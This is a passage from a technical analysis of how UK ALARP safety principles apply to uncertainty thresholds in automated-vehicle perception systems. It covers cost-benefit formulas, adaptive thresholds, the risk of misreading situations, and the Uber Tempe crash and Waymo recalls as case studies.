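It is harder to estimate how often an error leads to an injury. Suppose that on the busy street a vehicle hits half of the pedestrians it fails to detect, and that 5% of those it hits die, 35% suffer serious injuries and 60% slight ones. The average cost of a collision is then about £228,000, so H is £114,000. If other safeguards or the pedestrians' own reactions reduced the share it hits to one in ten, H would be about £23,000. If the vehicle hit everyone it failed to detect and killed 15% of them,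 H could approach £500,000. At walking pace, if one detection failure in 100 caused a slight injury, H would be £209.

Damage to property doesn't belong in H. Avoided damage counts as a saving for the duty holder, so D does not multiply it. If M is the damage the operator would pay for after an error, the net cost of the fallback is C − pM, and the threshold becomes

p* = (R + C/D) / (H + M/D)

Property damage affects the threshold most where people are unlikely to be hurt. According to Transport Scotland, the average damage-only collision causes £2,749 of property damage. If every missed obstacle at walking pace caused that much damage, the threshold would fall from 2.5 in 10,000 to about 0.3 in 10,000. Most of the case for caution would then come from the operator's own repair bills.

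### The other inputs

An operator can measure C from its own accounts. If a taxi earns £20 an hour (an invented figure), a fallback that takes 18 seconds costs 10p. Slowing for two seconds costs about 1p, and waiting a minute for a remote operator costs 33p plus the remote operator's time.

The probability p must also cover the whole fallback. A camera model with ten outputs a second produces 180 outputs in 18 seconds, and C is the cost of not acting on any of them, so p must be the probability of acting on a dangerous error at least once in those 18 seconds. This is the same as the probability for one output if all 180 are right or wrong together, but nearly 180 times as high if the errors are independent. Each independent error lasts only a tenth of a second, however, and will rarely hurt anyone, which lowers H. An engineer who took p from single frames and C from whole stops could be wrong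 by a factor of more than 100.

R is the hardest input to measure, and on the busy street an R of just 5p raises the threshold sixfold. If a slight injury is valued at £20,892, 5p corresponds to one slight injury in about 418,000 fallbacks, for example when the car behind fails to stop. To show at 95% confidence that the injury rate is no higher than this, an operator would need about 1.25 million fallbacks without an injury.

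Operators have a reason to overstate R, because a higher value lets them reject fewer outputs. But setting R to zero can increase harm. Suppose the true value is 5p and the system rejects an output with a 2 in 10 million chance of being wrong. Acting on that output has an expected harm of 2p, so using the fallback instead adds 3p of harm, and it also costs the operator 10p.

D differs from the other inputs because no measurement could reveal its value.

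The next table shows how sensitive the busy-street threshold is to H, C and D, with D covering the range of HSE's rules of thumb. It changes one input at a time and gives the threshold as a number of errors in 10 million outputs:

| Input | Range tried | Threshold if R is zero | Threshold if R is 5p |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | £20,000 to £500,000 | 5 to 0.2 | 30 to 1.2 |
| C | £0.01 to £1 | 0.1 to 10 | 5.1 to 15 |
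| D | 2 to 10 | 5 to 1 | 10 to 6 |

H matters equally in both columns, because the threshold is always inversely proportional to it. C and D matter a great deal if the fallback is harmless, but much less if it isn't. With R at 5p, multiplying C by 100 only triples the threshold, and choosing 10 rather than 2 for D changes it by less than a factor of two. By contrast, raising R from zero to 50p raises the threshold from 1 to 51 in 10 million. For a vehicle whose fallback is to brake in traffic, research on the dangers of braking would therefore do more to settle the threshold than a court ruling on gross disproportion.

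The system also needs a substitute for the true p, which it doesn't know. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. An uncertainty wrapper supplies u, an upper bound that is meant to overestimate p. The margin varies between conditions. In the invented wrapper results, the bound was 1.6 times the observed error rate for rain at night and 2.6 times for dry daylight, and in fog it was 0.6% although no errors had occurred. A system that compares u with p* will rarely act when it shouldn't, but it will be more cautious in rare conditions simply because there is less test data for them. The remedy is to test more in fog rather than loosen the threshold there.

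### More than one fallback

When a vehicle's camera output is uncertain, the vehicle can slow down without stopping. Suppose, again with invented figures, that on the busy street slowing down costs 1p and prevents 80% of the harm from an error, while stopping costs 10p and prevents all of it. Suppose also that neither action causes harm itself and that D is 10.

The operator must at least slow the vehicle unless the £0.01 cost is more than 10 × 0.8 × p × £100,000, which gives a threshold of 1 in 80 million. Stopping the vehicle costs another £0.09 and prevents the remaining 20% of the harm, so the threshold for stopping is about 1 in 2.2 million. The vehicle would drive normally below the lower threshold, slow down between the two, and stop above the higher one.

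If stopping were the only fallback, the vehicle would have to stop at any output above 1 in 10 million. Adding the cheaper option of slowing down makes it respond to much smaller doubts but stop less often. However, slowing down for outputs between 1 and 4.5 in 10 million might break HSE's rule against choosing a less protective option to save money, because stopping is reasonably practicable throughout that range when compared with driving on. An operator who wanted to slow down instead would have to persuade the inspector to consider the extra cost and extra benefit of stopping compared with slowing down.

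### Why the threshold needs a ceiling

The formula sets no upper limit on the threshold. Suppose a factory robot's only fallback is to halt a production line at a cost of £10,000. With H at £100,000, D at 10 and R at zero, p* is 1%, so the robot could act on outputs with almost a 1% chance of endangering someone.

The same gap exists in model development. Suppose the best available classifier misreads 1 stop sign in 200, and the cost of any improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. The classifier would pass the ALARP test, but a vehicle that relied on it and met ten stop signs a day would misread one about every 20 days, which isn't safe enough.

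HSE's upper limits on individual risk exist for such cases. A less obvious weakness of the formula is that its probability p applies to each output, whereas these limits apply to each person. On a quiet road where someone is in the path in only 1 frame out of 10,000, an uncertainty of 1 in 10 million is compatible with missing 1 pedestrian in 1,000.

Someone who lives on that road might step into the path of one of these vehicles 100 times a year. Under the same assumptions as before, a missed pedestrian has a 1 in 40 chance of dying. The resident's yearly risk of death is then 100 × 1/1,000 × 1/40, or 1 in 400, which is 25 times HSE's limit for members of the public. On the busy street, where someone is in the path in 1 frame out of 100, the same threshold allows the model to miss only 1 pedestrian in 100,000, so a person who steps into a vehicle's path just as often there has a yearly risk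 of 1 in 40,000.

So a threshold that looks very strict can be acceptable on a crowded street but intolerable on a quiet one, where a few people bear all the risk. A ceiling on u would have to be 1 in 250 million to protect the resident of the quiet road. It makes more sense to put the ceiling on the miss rate, which here means missing no more than 1 pedestrian in 25,000. About 75,000 independent encounters without a miss would support that rate at 95% confidence.

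A ceiling could come from HSE's limits or from other criteria. One requires a new system to add very little to existing death rates. Another requires it to be at least as safe as a comparable system already in use, so it can't be applied when nothing comparable exists. For automated vehicles, engineers also use a "positive risk balance", which requires the vehicles to cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. This can allow a higher failure rate than a limit based on death rates, because people crash fairly often.

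ALARP and a fixed target call for different evidence. Evidence for ALARP comes mostly from development, where engineers can record how much each round of new data or retraining helped and stop when further effort brings too little improvement. Evidence that a model meets a fixed target comes from a final test on fresh data, which doesn't improve the model. A model whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit will probably fail a test that requires 95% confidence, so developers have to aim well below the limit.

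A model can satisfy either criterion without satisfying the other. If it meets the target but a cheap improvement remains, the duty holder must still make the improvement. If the duty holder has done everything reasonably practicable and the model still misses the target, the vehicle can't rely on it. The duty holder can then spend more than ALARP requires, restrict the vehicle to places where the model meets the target, or give up the project. The system may therefore act on an output only if p is below p* and the model meets its fixed target in the current conditions.

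A limit on average risk allows a system to accept some outputs whose uncertainty is above the limit. Franc and colleagues prove that the best way to accept as many outputs as possible within such a limit is again to reject those above a single uncertainty threshold, and that this threshold is at or above the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 error in 100,000 and all errors are equally harmful. If 90% of outputs have an uncertainty of 0.1 in 100,000 and the other 10% have 5 in 100,000, the average is 0.59 in 100,000, so the system could accept them all, including those with five times the uncertainty the limit allows on average. Whether that is fair depends on whether the same people always bear the higher risk.

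### A check against the weld study

The weld study by Di Francesco and colleagues, three of whom have HSE affiliations, lets us compare the formula with a fuller calculation. Of the 246 radiographs in their test set, 77 showed sound welds, 64 showed cracks, 45 showed porosity (gas bubbles in the metal) and 60 showed lack of penetration, where the weld metal doesn't fill the joint. The model passed 2 of the cracked welds and 7 of the porous ones as sound. It raised a false alarm on 5 of the 77 sound welds.

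It passed none of the 60 welds that lacked penetration, but the researchers put the chance of passing such a weld at 1 in 64, because their statistical method in effect adds one imaginary result to every possible outcome. By the same method, the chance of passing a cracked weld is 3 in 68, or 4.4%, compared with 3.1% in the raw results. The method allows for a small sample, but it gives an average over the plausible error rates, whereas an uncertainty wrapper would use an upper bound.

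The researchers assumed that an inspection costs £350 and that repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. They expected about three-quarters of failures to be minor, costing around £50,000 each, and the rest to be major, costing £240,000 on average. They used the overall average of £97,500 for lack of penetration, half of that for a crack and a tenth for porosity.

In the hybrid arrangement, the inspector looks only at welds that the model reports as cracked or lacking penetration. We can use the formula to decide whether the inspector should also look at welds the model passes. If cracks are the only defect, C is £350, H is £48,750 and R is zero, so p* is 0.72% without a disproportion factor.

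Di Francesco and colleagues instead added up all the costs of each arrangement. They found that if cracks are the only defect, the hybrid arrangement is cheaper than inspecting everything when more than 87.2% of welds are sound. At that share, about 0.71% of the welds the model passes are cracked, so the two methods agree almost exactly. The equivalent share is 82.4% if the only defect is porosity, which is cheaper to miss.

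These results compare costs one for one. Multiplying the failure costs by a disproportion factor raises the share of sound welds at which the hybrid arrangement becomes acceptable:

| Disproportion factor | Cracks only | Equal mix of defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in the study | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| 2 | 93.3% | about 92% |
| 10 | 98.6% | about 98% |

In a project where 90% of the welds are sound and the rest are cracked, inspecting every weld costs about £282 per weld more than the hybrid arrangement and prevents failures worth about £215 per weld. The ordinary rule favours the hybrid, but under ALARP the company would have to inspect every weld, because a cost of 1.3 times the benefit is far from grossly disproportionate.

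The shift would be smaller if some of the failure costs were commercial losses, because D applies only to harm to people. The study uses a single cost for each failure and doesn't separate the two. The shift would also be smaller if the human inspector made mistakes, since inspecting everything would then prevent fewer failures.

In the study, removing all doubt about the model is worth £5,107 for 100 radiographs of welds that lack penetration. For those welds, inspecting everything is already the cheapest arrangement, and with a perfect inspector it is also the safest. More testing could only show that the model is good enough to replace the inspector. The £5,107 is therefore an expected saving on inspections and includes no added safety, so it would be wrong to multiply it by a disproportion factor of 10 and conclude that ALARP requires up to £51,070 of testing. A real test would remove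 only some of the doubt, so it is worth less than £5,107.

To replace the inspector on these welds, the model would have to wrongly pass fewer than about 0.36% of them as sound, which is £350 divided by £97,500. With a disproportion factor of 10, the limit is 0.036%. Further testing is then much less likely to justify the switch, so the most that testing could be worth falls well below £5,107. If a company already relies on a model, a higher disproportion factor can instead make testing worth more, because it increases the value of discovering that the model misses more defects than anyone thought.

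## May the accepted uncertainty rise when the situation is less dangerous?

With a disproportion factor of 10 in both situations, the ALARP formula gives a threshold of 1 in 20,000 at walking pace and 1 in 10 million on the busy street. Groß and colleagues, who proposed adaptive thresholds, would accept this difference. A safety regulator could still refuse to let one vehicle switch between the two thresholds, because the formula only compares harm with cost and several of the objections are about other things.

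### What a single threshold would do

Suppose an operator had to use one threshold everywhere. The table shows what the last small tightening of the threshold would cost for each £1 of harm it prevents. As before, an error does £200 of harm at walking pace and £100,000 on the busy street, and a harmless fallback costs 10p.

| Threshold | Cost per £1 of harm prevented, walking pace | Cost per £1 of harm prevented, busy street |
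|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million everywhere | £5,000 | £10 |
| 1 in 20,000 everywhere | £10 | £0.02 |
| 1 in 20,000 at walking pace, 1 in 10 million on the busy street | £10 | £10 |

A single threshold requires the operator to spend very different amounts to prevent the same injury in different places. The strict threshold requires spending £5,000 at walking pace to prevent £1 of harm, when the same money would prevent £500 of harm on the busy street. The loose threshold lets the vehicle skip a 10p stop on the busy street even when the expected harm is £5. With two thresholds, the required spending per pound of harm prevented is the same in both places, and no accepted output carries more than 1p of expected harm. A uniform standard could reasonably mean keeping that ratio constant, which requires different thresholds.

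Regulators already expect more safety effort where the danger is greater. *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021), a guideline from Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, states that duty holders may have to do more where harm is more likely or would be more severe. The same reasoning applies to short-term decisions, such as running a train with a fault, and long-term ones, such as introducing new trains.

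Integrity levels also grade requirements by danger. Each step on the SIL scale changes the permitted rate of dangerous failures by a factor of ten, and aviation has its own scale from A to E. But engineers normally fix a function's grade during design, based on its most demanding situation. A braking function that needs a high grade on the motorway keeps that grade in the car park. Integrity levels are therefore not a precedent for an adaptive threshold, which would change the requirement on one function as the situation changes.

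### A low risk is not an excuse

Under ALARP, a duty holder may omit a measure only if it costs too much, so a small risk is not enough reason by itself. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a customer's door two minutes early and is unsure whether the step is clear. Waiting for a better view would cost nothing and harm nobody, so C and R are both zero, which makes the threshold zero too. The robot therefore has to wait, even if the worst injury it could cause is a bruised shin.

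A more dangerous situation can also have a looser threshold. Suppose that an error on a motorway does £500,000 of harm, and that the only fallback is to stop in a live lane, which causes an average of £5 of harm. With C at 10p and D at 10, the threshold is about 1 in 100,000. That is 100 times the threshold for the busy street, although an error does five times as much harm. (The operator would first have to look for a better fallback, such as slowing gradually or pulling onto the hard shoulder.)

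The accepted uncertainty should rise when the fallback becomes more burdensome relative to the harm from an error, so "accept more uncertainty when the situation is less dangerous" is a poor rule. Groß and colleagues suggest speed as an input, which helps estimate the harm. An ALARP case would also need the burden and danger of falling back at that moment, which depend on factors such as how closely the next vehicle is following.

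### Reverse ALARP

The trucks raise a harder problem because they already have a safeguard, the worst-case gap. The best design in the simulation cut this gap from an average of 14.7 metres to 10.4. The operator would give up part of the safeguard to gain performance, and argue that the added risk is small compared with the gain.

Safety engineers call it reverse ALARP when someone uses a comparison of costs and benefits to justify removing or weakening an existing safeguard. ONRSR calls it "reverse SFAIRP". In its now-withdrawn approach to major hazard sites, HSE expected any relaxation of control measures to be exceptional. Its examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than previously thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk.

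That last example is a poor fit for a street that empties every evening, because HSE was writing about industrial sites, where such a change would normally last. Everyone else going home does not make the people still on the street at midnight any safer.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) applies the same caution to good practice, requiring that any alternative leave the risks no greater. If an inspector regarded the worst-case gap as good practice, the trucks would fail this test. Friction never exceeds 1.1 in the simulation, so the worst-case gap is never too short because of the leader's grip. A gap based on the learned estimate may be too short in up to 1 case in 100,000, which is a small added risk.

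In return for a shorter gap on dry roads, the operator could use the same kind of model to lengthen the gap when the following truck is on ice and can't brake as hard as the controller assumes. A controller with both changes might be safer than today's. An inspector would still ask why the operator could not lengthen the gap on ice and keep the full gap on dry roads. To answer, the operator would have to pass the ordinary ALARP test.

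One economic reason for resisting the removal of a safety measure doesn't apply well to thresholds. Buying and maintaining the invented shutdown system at the chemical plant would cost 9.5 times its benefit. Once the company has paid the £50,000 for installation, removing the system saves only the maintenance, which costs about 5.4 times the benefit, so the case for removing it is much weaker than the case against buying it was. A strict threshold costs almost nothing to install, and nearly all of its burden is the time the operator loses whenever an output is rejected.

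The best reply to the charge of reverse ALARP is that a new function may have no earlier standard to relax. There is no established uncertainty threshold for detecting pedestrians, so a developer who launches with one threshold for walking pace and another for busy streets has not relaxed an existing one.

Under this reply, a lot depends on when a company adopts the looser threshold. Suppose one company launches with 1 in 10 million everywhere, and a year later asks to relax the threshold to 1 in 20,000 at walking pace. A rival uses both thresholds from the first day. The two fleets end up equally safe, but only the first company has to overcome HSE's resistance to relaxing controls, so developers have a reason to start with looser thresholds. The resistance is still useful, because if companies could relax a standard whenever their own figures looked favourable, standards might only ever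 get looser.

### Dividing situations too finely

An operator who varies the threshold has to divide driving into situations, and the division itself can lower the standard. Under ISO 26262, engineers assign an ASIL according to how severe the harm could be, how much of the time the vehicle is in the situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The levels run from A to D, with D the most demanding. For a failure that could kill and that nobody could control, only exposure makes a difference (the shares of driving time are invented):

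| Situation | Share of driving time | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| City driving | 30% | D |
| City driving in rain | 5% | C |
| City driving in rain at night | 0.8% | B |

A pedestrian in the rain at night is in at least as much danger as any other pedestrian. The level falls from D to B only because the last row covers less driving. An engineer who divided all city driving into situations this narrow would find none that needed level D. Groß and colleagues quote the standard's warning against this "inappropriate lowering of the ASIL".

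The ALARP threshold doesn't have this problem because its formula doesn't include how often a situation occurs. Treating rain at night as a separate situation doesn't change the harm from an error or the cost of a stop.

Fine division can still distort the rest of an ALARP case. In *Interpreting ALARP*, Menon, Bloomfield and Clement found that safety cases commonly claim that a system's risk is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is ALARP. They explain that this doesn't follow, partly because a measure may cost too much for any single hazard but be worthwhile for all of them together.

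Suppose a thermal camera costs £2,000 over the life of a vehicle. It prevents harm worth £80 in rain at night, £70 in fog, £60 on unlit dry roads and £50 in snow. With a disproportion factor of 10, the benefit in rain at night justifies spending up to £800, and the other benefits justify less, so an operator who applied ALARP to each situation separately would reject the camera every time. The combined benefit of £260 justifies spending up to £2,600, so the operator has to buy the camera. The operator should therefore choose sensors and training data for the system as a whole before setting a threshold for each situation.

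### Margins for what nobody foresaw

Fenn and colleagues object to adaptive thresholds on aircraft design grounds. Airworthiness regulations require a fail-safe design, and official guidance lists eleven principles for achieving one. The tenth is to have "margins or factors of safety to allow for any undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". Fenn and colleagues argue that tolerating more uncertainty to gain performance violates the intent of this principle, even when the risk seems low. A designer who reduces the margin must also show that none of the smaller margins the system might use leads to unacceptable behaviour under any foreseeable operating conditions.

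In the truck example, the margin from assuming worst-case friction also protects against worn brakes, although nobody chose it for that purpose. At 70 km/h, with a true friction of 0.8 under the leader, the worst-case gap is 14.6 metres, and the follower could stop in time even if its brakes were 18% weaker than the designers assumed. With the margin selector's gap of 11.7 metres, it could tolerate brakes only 11% weaker.

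However, it does so unreliably. If the friction under the leader is 1.1, the same 14.6 metres leaves no room for weak brakes. A designer who worries about brakes would do better to add an explicit allowance for them, which would help on every surface. But the tenth principle is about dangers that no one has thought of, and no one can add an explicit allowance for those. A compromise would be to keep a fixed reserve that no uncertainty estimate can reduce, and let the threshold affect only the rest of the gap.

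Fenn and colleagues also warn of practical drift, in which small reductions in safety margins can accumulate across a network of systems such as air traffic control and airports. Everyone presumes that operations are still safe, although the risk has risen appreciably above the approved baseline.

Something similar could happen with the trucks. Suppose a maintenance manager learns that the gap is still sufficient with an 18% loss of braking, and lets the brakes wear until they are 15% weaker. Another team later installs the margin selector, assuming that the brakes perform as designed. The follower now needs 13.3 metres but has only 11.7, even though each decision was reasonable given what its makers believed about the rest of the system.

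An adaptive threshold could make some drift easier to detect, because the rule is explicit and software can record u for every output the vehicle acts on. As long as the bounds hold, the sum of those values is an upper limit on the expected number of dangerous errors. If the approved design allowed for two such errors a year across the fleet and the total is on track to reach five in a year, the operator knows something has changed. But the record would not show the worn brakes, because u covers only perception.

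The fail-safe objection is strongest where engineers can keep the full margin and still have a useful machine. A truck can assume worst-case friction and still do its job. For a pedestrian detector, the worst case is that someone is always in the way, and a vehicle that assumed this would never move. Its designers have to give up some of the margin everywhere, so they must decide how much to keep in each situation. Even for aircraft, Fenn and colleagues don't reject adaptive thresholds altogether. They consider the design unlikely to be acceptable in its current form, especially for functions with high assurance levels.

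### Time at risk

British nuclear regulators have long had to judge risks that change over time. In an appendix to its 2025 guide on ALARP, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) discusses maintenance that temporarily increases risk, plants near the end of their lives, and decommissioning, which can be dangerous in the short term but leaves the site safer. ONR doesn't regulate vehicles, but its conditions for accepting these risks are a useful test for an adaptive threshold.

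An adaptive threshold does not obviously create a time at risk. The expected harm from an accepted output is at most 1p both at walking pace and on the busy street, so by this measure the looser threshold does not raise the risk. On the motorway, however, the vehicle may act on an output with an expected harm of £5, about 500 times as much, because stopping there is so dangerous.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, distinguishes routine variation from periods of heightened risk. Starting up a process is routine, for example, but the duty holder must still show that safety measures are adequate throughout. Driving from a quiet street into a busy one also looks routine, but an operator who removed protection on the quiet street would have to justify doing so. The conditions for heightened risk indicate what an inspector might ask. Most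 of the conditions in the table appear in both the draft and the current edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). The last two come from the 2014 edition.

| ONR's condition | Would an adaptive threshold meet it? |
|---|---|
| The duty holder makes a specific case that the risk is ALARP | Yes, if the operator does this in advance for each type of situation |
| Short duration is not the only argument | Yes, if the argument is about harm and cost |
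| The case doesn't rely only on risk estimates or on averaging over time | Only if the vehicle has other safeguards |
| Operators can reverse the situation or regain control | Easily at walking pace, less so at speed |
| Monitoring confirms that the assumptions still hold | Only if the vehicle can recognise its situation |
| The period is as short as reasonably practicable | Not really, because the looser threshold returns every day |
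| The risk would not exceed ONR's limit if it continued | This needs a calculation for the person at greatest risk |

The condition about estimates is the most awkward because both u and the threshold are estimates. In the 2014 edition, ONR wants good engineering and administrative controls to be prominent in the safety case. A slow delivery robot might have a bumper that cuts the power on contact, which protects people even if u is wrong.

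Regaining control depends mainly on speed. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the truck's braking rate of 6.4 m/s², a vehicle at 5 km/h stops within about 30 centimetres, while one at 80 km/h needs about 41 metres. If the model misses a pedestrian in one camera frame but detects them in the next, the slower vehicle can usually still stop. This supports a looser threshold at low speed, even without assigning a money value to injuries.

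Averaging over a year can hide a serious short-term risk. Suppose a worker's risk of death runs at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year for five weeks and is negligible for the rest of the year. The yearly total is about 1 in 10,000, ONR's limit for accidents, but during those five weeks the rate is ten times that limit. In 2014, ONR wanted duty holders to avoid such periods except in special circumstances. The more permissive 2026 draft allows risk to exceed the annual level for a limited period if the duty holder has properly assessed and justified it.

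In the draft, ONR also discourages duty holders from changing how often they perform an activity just to reduce the annual figure. A taxi company would be making a similar change if it added motorway trips, where pedestrians are rare, to improve its average record on pedestrians.

The reason for accepting extra risk also matters. In its 2025 guide, ONR considers when a longer-term gain in safety may justify a short-term increase in risk. Decommissioning fits that description, but a shorter gap between trucks does not, because its main benefit is road capacity.

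A passage in the 2014 edition comes closest to supporting an adaptive threshold. In it, ONR wants protection to be "commensurate with the prevailing level of risk", but it is asking for more protection during periods of higher risk, without giving permission to remove protection when the risk is low. An operator could try to satisfy this by calling 1 in 20,000 the normal threshold and tightening it on busy streets. This would keep the same two thresholds but make the looser one the default, so a vehicle that failed to recognise a busy street would continue to use it. It is safer to make 1 in 10 million the default and allow the looser threshold only when there is good evidence that the vehicle is moving slowly and that little harm could result.

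### Who bears the risk

A system can meet a target on average while a few people bear most of the risk. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector on 10,000 driving images and counted the people it missed in different weather and light:

| Situation | People in the images | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 35% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 35% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 42% |
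| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 77% |

Twenty-two people are too few to give a reliable miss rate for fog. They also barely affect the average, since the overall share would have risen by only 0.02 percentage points if the detector had missed all of them. An engineer who monitored only the average would therefore have no reason to be more careful in fog. Herd and colleagues suggest either keeping the vehicle out of such conditions or collecting more data there first.

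Some mathematical guarantees explicitly allow this kind of concentration. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) bounds a robot's total risk across different surroundings. Designers can set aside a share of the total for the worst surroundings, where the robot's vision model can't detect hazards safely, and leave those surroundings out of part of the calculation. If the total were 5% and that share were 1%, the guarantee could hold even if the robot were unsafe every time it entered them. That may be tolerable if the surroundings are different each time, but not if they are always the same person's street.

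ALARP does not settle how to divide safety improvements between groups. Suppose 100,000 people walk near a fleet's routes by day and 5,000 others, mostly shift workers, walk there at night. For the same money, the operator could improve detection a little at all hours or a lot at night:

| Option | Yearly risk of death by day, per million | Yearly risk of death at night, per million | Deaths averted per year |
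|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 40 | |
| Improve both | 2 | 32 | 0.84 |
| Improve night only | 10 | 10 | 0.15 |

Reducing both risks averts more than five times as many deaths as reducing only the night risk, so cost-benefit analysis favours it. It also matches what Menon and colleagues call fairness in improvement, where every group gets a similar reduction in risk. Reducing only the night risk matches fairness in outcome, where the groups end up with similar risks. Menon and colleagues suggest this when one group bears a disproportionate share of the risk without justification. The shift workers have a good claim to it because they benefit no more from the taxis than anyone else.

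Limits on individual risk would not decide this case, because 40 in a million is below HSE's limit of 100 in a million for the public. HSE considers hypothetical people at greatest risk, and ONR holds that no individual may bear an unacceptable risk. These limits rule out the worst concentrations of risk, but the operator still has to choose within a wide range.

The threshold also affects how risk is shared between people inside and outside the vehicle. Needless braking mostly endangers passengers and the drivers behind, while missed detections mostly endanger pedestrians. On the busy street, counting 5p of harm from each fallback raised the threshold from 1 to 6 in 10 million. That may be the right balance overall, but it protects people who chose to take the taxi by accepting up to six times as much uncertainty about pedestrians, who made no such choice. The operator should report the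 change in risk for each group separately, because a single total would hide the shift in risk from passengers to pedestrians.

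## Can the system know how dangerous its situation is?

A vehicle can relax its threshold on an empty street only if it correctly detects that the street is empty. It usually does this with the same cameras and learned models whose errors the threshold is supposed to control. Fenn and colleagues point out that this is circular, because an adaptive threshold depends on a correct reading of the operating situation. Existing sensors may provide that reading in specific cases, but in general obtaining it "is itself the perception problem".

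Suppose a camera model misses the only pedestrian on a quiet street and reports "path clear". If the system estimates danger by counting the people it detects, it counts none and switches to the looser threshold. The same mistake therefore produces the wrong output and weakens the check that might have rejected it.

Supporters of the adaptive approach accept much of this. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, which shares an author with the paper that proposed adaptive thresholds, concedes that judging outside risks often requires AI-based perception. It lists two problems as unsolved: deciding which risk factors matter, and combining them into a boundary between safe and unsafe situations.

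### What a misreading costs

Take two of the thresholds that the ALARP formula gave: 2.5 in 10,000 for a safe situation, and 6 in 10 million for a dangerous one where braking carries some risk. Let q be the share of dangerous situations that the system reads as safe. The average error probability it may accept in dangerous situations is then

(1 − q) × 6 in 10 million + q × 2.5 in 10,000

If q is 1%, this comes to about 3 in a million, five times what the designers intended. The rare misreadings contribute four-fifths of it, because the looser threshold is 417 times the stricter one. Thresholds that are closer together are much less sensitive to misreading. The table shows how many times the intended error probability the system may accept:

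| Dangerous situations read as safe | Thresholds 10 times apart | Thresholds 417 times apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 43 |

Groß and colleagues set their thresholds ten times apart, so their design could tolerate a fairly poor reading of the situation. With the wider pair, even limiting the increase to a factor of two requires a misreading rate below about 1 in 400. To show that at 95% confidence, a developer would need to test the system in about 1,250 independent dangerous situations without a misreading.

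These figures assume that u is a valid bound for each output, not just on average across a group. The error rate may be far higher than average in situations the system misreads, since it often misreads them because it missed a person. Suppose 1 in 100 "path clear" reports is wrong in the dangerous situations that the system reads as safe. With q at 1%, those errors alone would amount to 1 in 10,000 across all dangerous situations, about 170 times the intended limit. The wrapper's bound for "quiet street" could still be correct on average, because most of the streets in that group really are quiet.

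An engineer can allow for misreadings when setting the looser threshold. If 1 in 100 of the situations the system reads as safe is actually dangerous, the average harm from an error is 0.99 × £200 + 0.01 × £100,000, or about £1,200 instead of £200. The threshold then falls from 2.5 in 10,000 to about 0.4 in 10,000. If errors are also ten times as likely in the misread situations, the threshold falls to about 5 in a million. That is still nine times as loose as the strict threshold, but much closer to it than before.

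### Misread situations on real roads

The accident and recall records below are evidence of how automated vehicles misjudge danger. An adaptive uncertainty threshold would be subject to the same misjudgments, although none of the records describes one.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself with a human operator on board. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US transport accident investigator, reconstructs how the software classified her:

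| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the same two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
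| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever its classification of her changed, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard merely to reduce the impact. It began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

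The sensors had detected something in good time, but the system misclassified it and predicted its path wrongly. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. By then the classification had changed several times. A rule that treated an unstable classification as high uncertainty and slowed the car could have taken effect in time. This is easy to see in hindsight, but to set such a rule beforehand, Uber would have needed to know how often classifications fluctuate harmlessly.

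Uber chose to delay braking, tolerating uncertainty to avoid needless fallbacks. It applied the delay in emergencies, where an error could do the most harm, and relied on the operator to intervene during the delay. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

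A less serious collision gives a closer parallel to a misjudged H, the harm expected from an error. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole was inside the road boundary, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
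- The perception system gave it a low "damage score".
- It was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

The filing doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how bad hitting the object would be. The car could therefore detect a pole and still misjudge the consequences of hitting it. The map didn't compensate, even though it needed no learned perception at the time. Nobody was hurt, as we would expect if the argument for looser thresholds at low speed is right.

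In 2025, Waymo cars recognised school buses but misread the situation. They stopped, or began to stop, for buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a new method of predicting what other road users intend. With this method, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and should move. The feature that keeps cars from obstructing buses had not caused this problem before the update, so changing one part of the software had altered how another part interpreted the scene.

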